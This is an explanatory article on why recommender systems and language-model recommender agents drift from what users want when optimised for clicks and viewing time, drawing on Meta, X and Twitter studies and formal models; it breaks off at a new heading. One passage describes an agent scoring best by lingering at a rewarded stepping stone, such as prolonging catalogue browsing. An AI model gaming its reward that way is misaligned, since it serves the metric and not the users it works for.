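# Aligning recommender agents with what users want rather than with engagement signals

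## What is a recommender agent, and what is it trained to do?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person from a catalogue too large to browse. Such systems order the posts in a social media feed, the products on a shop's front page and the songs in a personal playlist. The term "recommender agent" covers any such system, but in recent research it usually means one built around a language model, which can hold a conversation, plan several steps ahead and use other software.

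Most recommenders learn from engagement signals, which are records of behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and seconds watched. Engineers use these signals as a proxy, a measurable quantity they optimise in place of what users want. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, platforms tune their feeds to maximise outcomes including session length, engagement and return visits, because these represent attention that a company can sell to advertisers.

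### One request through a feed

People use Instagram's Explore section to find something new. Hundreds of millions open it every day, and it draws on billions of photos and videos. No large model can examine them all while someone waits for a screen to load, so the system narrows them down in stages (Meta, 2023).

The funnel starts with retrieval. One neural network turns data about the user into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. A second network does the same for each item. In training, the two networks learn to put users close to the items they engaged with, such as ones they liked. The system can compute the item embeddings in advance, so when a request arrives it only has to compute the user's embedding and look up the nearest items. This takes little computation, but the networks can't use information about the particular pairing of user and item, which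 Meta's engineers call the most powerful kind. Other retrieval sources add trending posts and items similar to ones the user has liked or saved. This stage produces up to 1,500 candidates, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a page the company updated in June 2026.

A light model then cuts the candidates to 100. In the 2023 version, this model was trained to predict which items the heavier model after it would rank highest. Predicted engagement therefore determines which items are discarded as well as which are ranked first. A video that few people click may never reach the final ranking, even if this particular user would have been glad to find it.

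The heavier model, which does the ranking, predicts many responses to each remaining item: whether the user will like it, save it, comment on it, reshare it, follow its author, look at it for more than five seconds, watch more than 95% of it, or press "Not Interested". A value formula combines these predictions into one score per item, and the items are ordered by score. Hand-written rules then adjust the result, for example by removing harmful posts or stopping one author from filling the screen. Facebook's main feed used a similar process (Facebook, 2021). A light model picked about 500 posts from the thousand or more available to a typical user each day, and a weighted sum of predictions determined their order.

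### The value formula

In slightly simplified notation, the formula that Meta's engineers published is

score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) − w₃ · P(see less) + …

Here P(click) is the predicted probability that this user will click this item, "see less" is a request for fewer items of that kind, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that the company sets. A two-term version, score = P(click) + w · P(like), can show what the weights do.

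| Video | P(click) | P(like) | Score with w = 5 | Score with w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The user sees videos A, B and C in that order when a like has a weight of 5, and in reverse order when it has a weight of 10. The whole change happens between 7 and 7.5, although the videos, the user and the predictions stay the same. More data would make the predicted probabilities more accurate, but it wouldn't determine whether a like is worth five clicks or ten, so someone at the company has to make that value judgement.

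Engineers often make this judgement indirectly. At Instagram they can choose a goal metric, limit how far other metrics may fall, and have an optimisation procedure search for weights in live tests, which sometimes takes more than a month. In that case, they make the judgement when they choose the goal metric. Facebook's engineers wrote that they surveyed people about which interactions were meaningful and which posts were worth their time, and used the answers to guide the weights.

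X offers the most detailed public example. In 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it became the first major platform to publish such a formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*. On 13 August 2026, it added the working weights of its current system to its public code, as Antipov (2026) reported for a Russian technology site in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A blog analysis of that code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234.

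The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of past actions, so many readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probabilities are tiny and need a large multiplier to affect the score. A 0.1% chance that this viewer will report the post takes 0.234 off its score, about what a 47% chance of a like would add.

The weights also change between releases. Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the like weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. Measured in likes, the penalty therefore fell slightly, from about 86 to about 79.

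A badly chosen weight can promote "ragebait", posts that exist to make people angry. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait on the platform. Angry people reply, and the formula rewarded posts likely to draw replies. X responded by raising the reply weight for posts by friends, and Bier said that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes that figure without supporting data. Bier called the change a "15x boost", but it appears smaller in the published code, which adds a bonus of 15 to the usual weight of 5. That makes the weight four times its normal value, and only for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other.

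### Implicit and explicit feedback

Engineers divide the data for these predictions into two kinds. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records without the user setting out to give an opinion, such as watching, scrolling or closing a video after a few seconds. Explicit feedback is an opinion that the user gives on purpose, such as a survey answer. Meta cites its "Show More / Show Less" buttons as an example. A like falls somewhere in between, because the user presses the button deliberately, but perhaps to encourage a friend, and the platform logs it along with the user's other behaviour.

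Training relies mostly on implicit feedback, mainly because there is much more of it. The system can record a viewing time for every item that appears on a screen, even if the user never presses a button, whereas giving an opinion takes effort and most people seldom do it. Implicit feedback also arrives immediately, which suits a system like Explore that can retrain its models every hour.

The value formula adds to the imbalance. Facebook's engineers pointed out that an action a person rarely takes has almost no effect on that person's ranking, because its predicted probability stays near zero. They considered this an advantage, and it probably is one for someone who never comments. But for someone who dislikes much of what they see and never presses "Not Interested", the term meant to protect them stays close to zero. X's very large negative weights are one way to compensate.

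Much of the effort still goes into making better use of implicit feedback. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing an article may well be better evidence of interest than a quick like, but people also finish articles that annoy them.

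### Three senses of "preference"

Suppose someone watches celebrity gossip for half an hour most evenings. In a survey, they ask for less gossip and more news. After thinking it over, they decide that some gossip after work is fine, but an hour at midnight is not. Which of these preferences should a recommender serve?

The evening viewing is a revealed preference, meaning what a person's behaviour suggests they want. Its merit is that it reflects real choices about how to spend time, but behaviour has many causes. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) observed in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user might reply to a post out of anger, click on it just to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation, which some theorists describe as a conflict between two selves. Behaviour also depends on what the system offers, since users can't click on a video that the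 retrieval stage dropped.

A survey answer is a stated preference, what a person says they want when asked. It can reveal regret that clicks would not show. But it can also reflect who someone would like to be or how the question was worded, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Serving stated preferences also doesn't guarantee a good result for everybody else. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm chose for them. Ranking by stated preference instead reduced angry, partisan and hostile content but potentially reinforced echo chambers.

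The weekend verdict comes closest to a preference on reflection, meaning what a person would want after enough time and information to think it through. Many people would call this the real preference, and it does have some authority, since the person can weigh both the evenings and the survey answer. But it is mostly hypothetical. Few users ever reflect this way, the result may depend on who prompts them and how, and a designer who claims to know the outcome in advance can use it to justify almost anything. It can also undervalue small pleasures that the evening viewer was right to value.

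There are three kinds of evidence about what users want, each with its own errors. Better measurement would not reveal a single true preference behind them, so anyone who promises to align a recommender with its users has to say how they will weigh the three.

### What language-model agents add

A conventional feed gives people few ways to say what they want, and language-model agents are partly an attempt to fix that. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) gives the example of a parent who asks an agent for help with a Mickey Mouse birthday party. A ranked list based on past clicks would be little use to this parent. The agent instead asks about colours and diets, learns that the food must be gluten-free, proposes a set of items, and revises it when the parent wants a bigger cake and some balloons.

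*Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, breaks such an agent into parts. A controller around the language model handles planning. For example, it splits "a birthday party" into cake, decorations and favours, and decides what to do next. A profile holds lasting facts about the user, often in plain words. In one system, InteRecAgent, the language model extracts lists of what the user likes, dislikes and expects from the conversation, and the profile stores them. Memory holds the current exchange and records of earlier ones, along with general conclusions from them. Tools are other programs the agent can call, such as a product database, a web search or an ordinary ranking model.

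A profile in plain words is easier for a user to inspect than an embedding, but Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo warn that a mistaken summary can distort it and that stale memories can contaminate later recommendations. Adding agents also doesn't reliably improve results. In their pilot study on Amazon shopping histories, a single call to a language model gave the best trade-off on representative samples, and teams of agents helped mainly with users whose histories were unusually varied.

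Lin and colleagues sort the literature by the role that the agent plays:

- **Assisting a recommender.** The agent interprets requests, fetches evidence or filters results, while a conventional model still produces the final ranking.
- **Being the recommender.** The agent decides what to recommend and how to justify it. Conventional models, if there are any, become tools.
- **Simulating the user.** The agent generates clicks, ratings or complaints, so that developers can train or test a recommender without people.

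The survey lists InteRecAgent both as an agent that assists a recommender and as an agent that is the recommender. The two roles differ in which component decides the final ranking, and that can be hard to determine in a system with many parts. The distinction matters for alignment because a conversational agent may still leave the ranking of the full catalogue to a conventional model, as AgentDR does. If that model was trained on clicks, the system inherits its click-based standard for a good item, however closely the agent attends to what the user says.

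On paper, the goal of these agents is something better than clicks. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Recommender Systems in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, define it as

max over π of E[ U(u, R(u, e, a)) ]

The objective is to choose the agent's policy π, its rule for deciding what to do, so that the recommendations R that agent a makes to user u in context e have the highest expected utility U for that user. Few would object to this aim, but nobody observes U. The same paper has its agents learn from user feedback, and it criticises existing recommenders because implicit feedback cannot separate passing actions from lasting preferences.

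A recommender therefore needs an assumption that connects what it records to what it is supposed to maximise. Milli and colleagues made theirs explicit. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimated the probability that a user valued a tweet from everything the user did with it. This required fixing the meaning of one behaviour in advance, so they assumed that people almost never value a tweet when they press Twitter's "See less often" button on it. Using data on millions of users, they then estimated that a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger evidence than a click. Starting from a different button would have slightly changed what "value" meant.

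## Why can more engagement leave users worse off?

Many platforms treat time spent as evidence of value, which is often reasonable because people tend to stay longer when they get more out of a session. But a session can also run long because the user finds it hard to stop, and viewing times alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Suppose that after each item a user goes on to another with probability p. The expected session length is then 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) items. On one feed, p is 0.5 and each item is worth 1 more to the user than what they would otherwise have done with the time, so on average they see 2 items and gain 2. On another feed, p is 0.9 and each item is worth 0.2 less than the alternative, so on average they see 10 items and lose 2. If the platform ran an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one feed or the other, average sessions would be five times as long on the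 harmful feed.

### Two selves in one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of potato chips to explain why people might keep watching when it leaves them worse off. A party guest eats nearly all the chips, and the host, who wants the guest to be happy, refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have been more confident that the guest wanted a refill.

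Their model divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. They count the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The platform in the model wants users to be happy, but it observes only how long each session lasts. Three properties of the content determine the outcome:

- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding to.
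- Span, q, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- Value, v, is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.

The user could also spend the time elsewhere, which the model counts as worth 1 per item. On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and each brings a net benefit of v − 1. After that, the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those extra items bring no benefit and cost 1 each in lost time. Therefore

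items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The impulsive overrun, p/(1 − p), lengthens the session by exactly as much as it reduces the benefit. Here is what happens when q is 0.5, v is 3 and only moreishness changes:

| Moreishness p | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

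A platform that tunes this feed for session length will settle at 0.8, where sessions are longest and the user gets no benefit from them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. If the platform goes slightly further, the user quits "cold turkey", even though sessions had been getting longer until then. A five-item session brings a benefit of 1 in the table, but it would bring 10 with q = 0.8 and no moreishness.

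The last row also differs from the two-feed calculation. In the full model, nobody loses 2 on average, because the reflective self foresees a loss and never opens the app. Optimising engagement can therefore eliminate the benefit of using the platform, but it can't leave users worse off than if they had stayed away. They can end up worse off only if they misjudge how much they will lose from a session, or start one without having decided to, as when a friend sends a video and the next one starts.

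Moreishness can also be good for users. Suppose that more moreish content is also more enjoyable, with v = 3 + 2p and q still at 0.5. The user then does best at p = 0.5, with 3 items and a net benefit of 5. Engagement keeps rising until p reaches about 0.88, where the user sees 9.5 items and the net benefit is back to zero. Raising p to increase engagement therefore helps users up to 0.5, but the platform can't tell from session lengths when it has passed that point.

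Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best content for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case can arise even when users have perfect self-control. Suppose each video takes time worth 1 to the user. One short repair video worth 5 then gives a net benefit of 4. A series that averages five parts, each worth 1.5, gives only 2.5 but produces five times the engagement.

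They also give conditions under which engagement is a nearly ideal target. Suppose that no content has moreishness above a, and that the value of all content lies within b of some level v₀. Choosing content for engagement then costs the user at most

2b · (items seen with the best content) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and a best session of five items, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a benefit of around 10. So under this theory, whether more engagement is bad for users depends on the content, and a platform can't determine p, q and v from its logs.

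The model assumes that users know roughly what a session will be worth to them, that their tastes stay fixed, and that the mix of content doesn't change during a session. An experiment shows why the mix matters. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that a "sleep reminder" campaign on a major short-video platform led to a lasting rise in both late-night and overall use, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested that break reminders in a very moreish feed might shorten sessions and leave users better off. According to the 2026 study, the campaign changed what people saw, and the recommender learned from their responses to match videos to them more closely. It is still unclear whether those users were better off.

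### Temptation and the choice of what to watch

On services such as YouTube and Netflix, people also have to choose an item, and they can always do something else. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) scores each option for each user on enrichment, the benefit of consuming it, and temptation, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two. The made-up scores below illustrate this for a user who weights enrichment at 0.4 and temptation at 0.6.

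| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Good comedy | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Prank clip | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user goes off to scroll and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the comedy, the user watches it and gets 6. Adding the prank clip to the page lowers this to 2, even though the comedy is still there. One of the three researchers had the same problem with *Lawrence of Arabia*, which they ordered on DVD from Netflix and returned unwatched four months later. They finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

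A platform that wants to help therefore has to maximise the enrichment of what people consume, which requires knowing what they would do without its recommendations. It may be best to recommend nothing to a student who should be revising for an exam. Anwar and colleagues prove that a simple item-by-item rule is optimal when the platform knows all the scores. In practice the platform has to estimate them, and the researchers' method assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one. That seems plausible for film ratings, but less obviously true of a quick thumbs-up.

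### Mild and intense enjoyment

In the next model, users have no trouble with self-control and always pick the option they like best. Engagement still misleads the platform, because a click shows that a user preferred an item but not by how much.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items per visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same positive average value, V, for everyone. A small fraction f of users values niche items at (1 − f)/f and everyone else values them at −1, so their average value across all users is zero. If f is 1%, one user in a hundred values niche items at 99. Every option, including picking neither, also gets a random bonus or penalty, so choices vary from visit to visit.

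Engagement is the chance that the user picks something. Besbes and colleagues prove that if f is small enough, a platform maximises engagement by showing two popular items on every visit. With V = 1, users pick something on 84% of visits. Finding an enthusiast could raise that person's figure to nearly 100%, but a gain of about 16 percentage points for one user in a hundred doesn't make up for the engagement lost by boring the other ninety-nine. The same discovery would raise the value the enthusiast gets per visit from about 2 to about 99.

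The alternative policy, PEAR, starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item. After every choice it updates the probability that the user is an enthusiast, and it switches to two popular items once that probability falls below f. When enthusiasts are very rare and very keen, passing over the niche item on a single visit is enough to bring the probability below f. With V = 1, 91% of non-enthusiasts do this on their first visit, so the search for enthusiasts has little downside.

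PEAR raises average utility without the platform ever measuring it, but it also lowers engagement overall. The size of that drop depends on how much weight the platform gives to future visits. If only the current visit counts, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%. If each future visit counts 99% as much as the one before, engagement falls by only 0.12% and utility rises by 53.4%.

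The 53% gain goes entirely to the enthusiasts, while everyone else has a slightly worse first visit or two. The enthusiasts, a fraction f of users, gain about 1/f each, which adds about 1 to the average however small f is. The baseline is 1.86, so that is a gain of roughly 54%. The result assumes that as a group of fans shrinks, their enjoyment grows without limit. A less extreme version of this seems right for some hobbies and music, but I would not expect a 50% gain from a real catalogue based on this result.

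PEAR also requires V and f in advance. Besbes and colleagues drop this requirement in simulations where the platform shows mixed pairs for a trial period, then sticks with whichever type the user chose more often. When strong niche tastes were rare enough, users again gained a lot with little loss of engagement. But the model has only one kind of niche item and leaves out boredom and changing tastes. With hundreds of niches to try, the trial period would presumably be much longer.

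The conflict here arises because finding enthusiasts reduces engagement. Once the platform knows who they are, showing them niche items raises engagement too. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, uses a model in which better matching also raises engagement. It moves users from a popular default to the title that suits them best, and some of them would otherwise have watched nothing.

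### Goodhart's law and incomplete proxies

These are all cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) studies this in a toy society. Its members play a game with their neighbours in which each can cooperate or cheat, and anyone stuck with a cheat can ask a recommender for a new partner. Each request counts as engagement. Among the simple rules tested, always recommending cheats produced the most engagement, because members soon asked to replace the new partner too. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement usually left the society worse off than those trained to maximise cooperation.

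In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm. In their recommendation example, a designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

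Suppose the two measured attributes, revenue and quality, start at 3 each and the two unmeasured ones, diversity and well-being, start at 6 each, for a total of 18. Optimisation first moves all four to 5, which raises the total to 20, the highest possible. But the proxy can still rise, so optimisation continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero. The proxy has more than doubled, from 6 to 14.1, but the total has fallen to 14.1. An early test of this proxy would have been encouraging, because the proxy and the total both rise at first.

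Their theorem generalises the example. If a proxy omits anything the designer cares about, enough optimisation will push the designer's utility below any chosen level, under two conditions. First, going too far in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, some omitted attribute must have enough room to fall. In the example, the floor at zero limits the damage. On a real platform, diversity also has a floor, since a feed can't be less varied than one kind of video, but the floor for a community's well-being is hard to locate. The theorem also describes the end point of optimisation, and a company may stop well short of it.

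Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the proxy improves. Instagram's engineers do something similar when they limit how far other metrics may fall, but they can do this only for metrics they have. The second is to keep revising the proxy to include whatever matters most at the moment. In their model, this works if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and the revisions come before conditions have changed too much. X's frequent changes to its weights would be an example of the second remedy only if the company can tell which neglected attribute has become urgent.

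A nearly correct proxy may not be good enough either. In the two-selves model, slightly moreish content does only slight harm. But *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which a small error ruins the result. An agent can reach a goal worth M, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state, or it can wait at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. If the proxy gives the stepping stone a reward of just M/20, the agent scores best by staying there and never reaching the goal. Browsing a film catalogue is such a stepping stone, and a recommender that is rewarded slightly for each minute of browsing can score higher by prolonging it.

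### Creators who adapt to the metric

So far the supply of content has stayed the same whatever the platform optimises. In reality creators study what gets recommended and make more of it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a contest. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality, which is expensive, and how much to use tricks such as clickbait or outrage, which are cheap. In their simplest version,

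engagement = quality + tricks

user's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the value of a post that took no effort. The platform recommends the most engaging post among those that leave the user with a benefit of at least zero, because the user would ignore anything worse.

With t = 1 and α = 1, a creator can use tricks up to a level of 1 with no quality. To raise tricks to 3, the creator needs a quality of 2 to keep the user from leaving. The post then has an engagement of 5 and a benefit of zero. Competition therefore drives tricks and quality up together, and Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are alike and tricks take some effort, posts with more tricks never have lower quality. This fits the common experience of finding a well-researched video behind a clickbait thumbnail.

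They looked for the same pattern in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, using the tweet author's apparent anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was practically zero. I don't think this is strong support, because likes are themselves an engagement signal and the data fit just as well with the simpler idea that anger attracts likes.

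One theorem compares engagement-based ranking with choosing at random from posts that users would accept. If users are alike and effortless posts are worth something to them, random choice leaves them better off. Creators gain nothing from tricks under random choice, so users get a plain post worth α. Under engagement-based ranking, if tricks take no effort, creators add them until the user's benefit falls to zero. But when effortless posts are worth nothing, both methods leave users with zero benefit, and when users differ in their tolerance for tricks, either method can be better for them. The theorem is therefore more of a concern for platforms where people value posts that take little effort, such as friends' holiday photos, than for those where a worthwhile item takes months to make.

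Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, as in a case constructed by Immorlica and colleagues. When users differ enough in how many tricks they will tolerate, each creator aims at one small group and invests little in quality. This doesn't happen when users are all alike.

They also argue that platforms should publish their formulas, as X has done. Creators would then spend less effort working out how to game the ranking and, in the model, more on quality. When users are identical and tricks take no effort, people consume the same quality as they would if the platform ranked by quality directly. But in that same case, if effortless posts have some value, tricks reduce the user's benefit to zero. The argument for transparency therefore establishes that posts would be better made, but not that users would be better off.

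### Bad inference or bad incentives?

Advertising alone does not explain why more engagement can leave users worse off. A company that sells attention profits from long sessions whether or not users benefit, but Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately exclude that motive from their model. Their platform aims only to benefit its users, and it still serves them badly because it wrongly assumes that their behaviour shows what they prefer. They note that a browser plug-in built by an altruistic outsider to re-rank the feed for the user's sake would do no better. With only the user's activity to go on, it would also have to favour whatever produced more engagement.

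Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, make the same point with a "smart" pantry that restocks according to what its owner eats. They assume the maker sells it like any other appliance, so it earns nothing from overeating. The pantry could still keep ordering the biscuits its owner is trying to give up. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, adds a reason to expect such errors. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements, which makes them easier to predict, so a system trained for accurate prediction will tend to learn them best.

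These arguments prove that bad inference is enough to cause harm, but not that it causes the harm on any existing platform. In the two-selves model, a greedy company that knew p, q and v exactly and earned money by the minute would choose the same content as a well-meaning one that misreads session lengths. A feed full of moreish videos therefore doesn't favor either explanation. A better test is what a company does after it learns of the gap between engagement and what users want. Many platforms survey their users, so they can't claim complete ignorance of it.

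Incentives also matter much more for some of these problems than for others. In the example with q = 0.5 and v = 3, removing all moreishness cuts the session from 6 items to 2. A company funded by advertising would have a strong reason to keep the feed moreish, unless the change brought back enough people who had been staying away. Helping users find niche items, by contrast, reduces a patient platform's engagement by only about a tenth of a percent in the model of Besbes and colleagues. If such a platform fails to help them, the most likely explanation is that nobody measured what users were missing, or that managers were judged on short-term figures. Better inference could therefore fix the niche problem almost by itself, while fixing the moreish feed would also require a company willing to accept shorter sessions.

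### When behaviour is a good guide

According to *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024), people's choices reveal what they would want on reflection only if they have adequate information, a rich enough set of options and sufficient self-control. A person who compares several vacuum cleaners before buying one comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but someone who lets a video app run at midnight does not, even though the app collects far more data about them.

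By these standards, behaviour should be the most reliable guide to what people want when they choose deliberately among items of similar value, know what they are getting, and creators can't easily make the items look better than they are. Albums that a listener goes back to and staple groceries seem to qualify. Some field evidence suggests that personalisation can help in such settings. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalised rankings brought consumers substantial but uneven gains over bestseller lists. Films may be harder, because people have to choose before they have seen them. Even so, *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do.

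How well engagement reflects what users want depends on the signal as well as the type of content. For repair videos, time spent is a poor guide because a user who finds the answer quickly will leave. For short entertainment clips, time spent is easy to record but especially hard to interpret, since it rises both when users enjoy the clips and when they find them hard to stop watching. Clicks are weak evidence of an article's value when the headline is easier to improve than the article.

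A platform can also test which kind of content it has. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a session whether the time was well spent, and comparing the answers with the session's length. In their model, once sessions pass a certain length, longer ones are more worthwhile if span exceeds moreishness and less worthwhile if moreishness exceeds span. Design changes can also help identify moreish content. If switching on autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish, and the platform should give less weight to the hours people spend on it.

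## How far apart are what people engage with and what they say they want?

To measure the gap, researchers have to ask users what they want, ideally about the posts a system picked for them. The most thorough attempt was a study of Twitter.

### Twitter's algorithm against a plain timeline

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a February 2023 experiment with 806 American Twitter users recruited on a website for paid online tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them, hiding the page while it did so to keep them from reading ahead. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked several questions about each tweet, including whether the participant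 wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Participants could answer yes, no or indifferent.

A timeline of followed accounts already reflects a deliberate choice, which makes it a harder test for the algorithm than random tweets would be.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| User wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
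| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

The gaps are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely answers normally vary. When two bell curves are 0.06 standard deviations apart, a random draw from the higher curve is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 52% of the time. This rises to 55% at 0.18 standard deviations and 63% at 0.47.

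Overall, users' stated preference for the algorithm's tweets over a plain timeline of recent tweets was barely detectable, and on politics they preferred the plain timeline. In Twitter's internal A/B tests, however, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform.

The algorithm affected anger far more than approval. Of the political tweets it chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline. Readers reported more happiness with the algorithm, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had predicted more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because platforms test whether users come back.

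The overall figure still favours the algorithm. Since it did worse on politics, it presumably did better on other topics, and someone who uses Twitter mainly for sport or music may have had little reason to complain.

### A timeline built from users' answers

The researchers then simulated a different ranking. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, breaking ties at random. Users were bound to approve of this timeline more, because their own answers determined it.

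The new timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline, and more happiness. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new timeline was therefore calmer partly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side. Its effect on how readers felt about either side was not significantly different. Tweets from the other side made up 16% of the political tweets Twitter's algorithm showed users, compared with 11% of those from accounts they had chosen to follow.

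This side effect may be avoidable. Users could give only three answers about each tweet, so many tweets tied. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side. The tied tweets had equal ratings, so the less hostile feed was just as good by users' own ratings.

But the pool held only twenty tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from political opponents if there had been more to choose from. The participants were also more Democratic and younger than Twitter users in general (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in a 2020 national survey). The algorithm influenced even the chronological timeline, because users follow accounts it has shown them and people who tweet learn what it rewards. X has since changed its ranking system, so these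 figures describe only the feed of early 2023.

### A later check on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. They asked people about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the security of society, rather than about individual posts. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

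A rank correlation measures how closely these results match each person's own values. It is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well (0.30), while the values the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. It is therefore safer to conclude that X's algorithm favoured values that Democrats didn't share.

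Values are a looser yardstick than the question in the Twitter experiment. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may have no wish to read about it, and may use X mainly to argue or to follow football. But the study also compared different engagement signals, and here the results are more useful for anyone designing a value formula:

| Signal | Match with Democrats' values | Match with Republicans' values |
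|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. This fits the account of ragebait that X's former head of product gave in 2026, but the evidence is limited. The data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Nobody has yet tested the loop with an experiment.

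### Feeds that people arrange themselves

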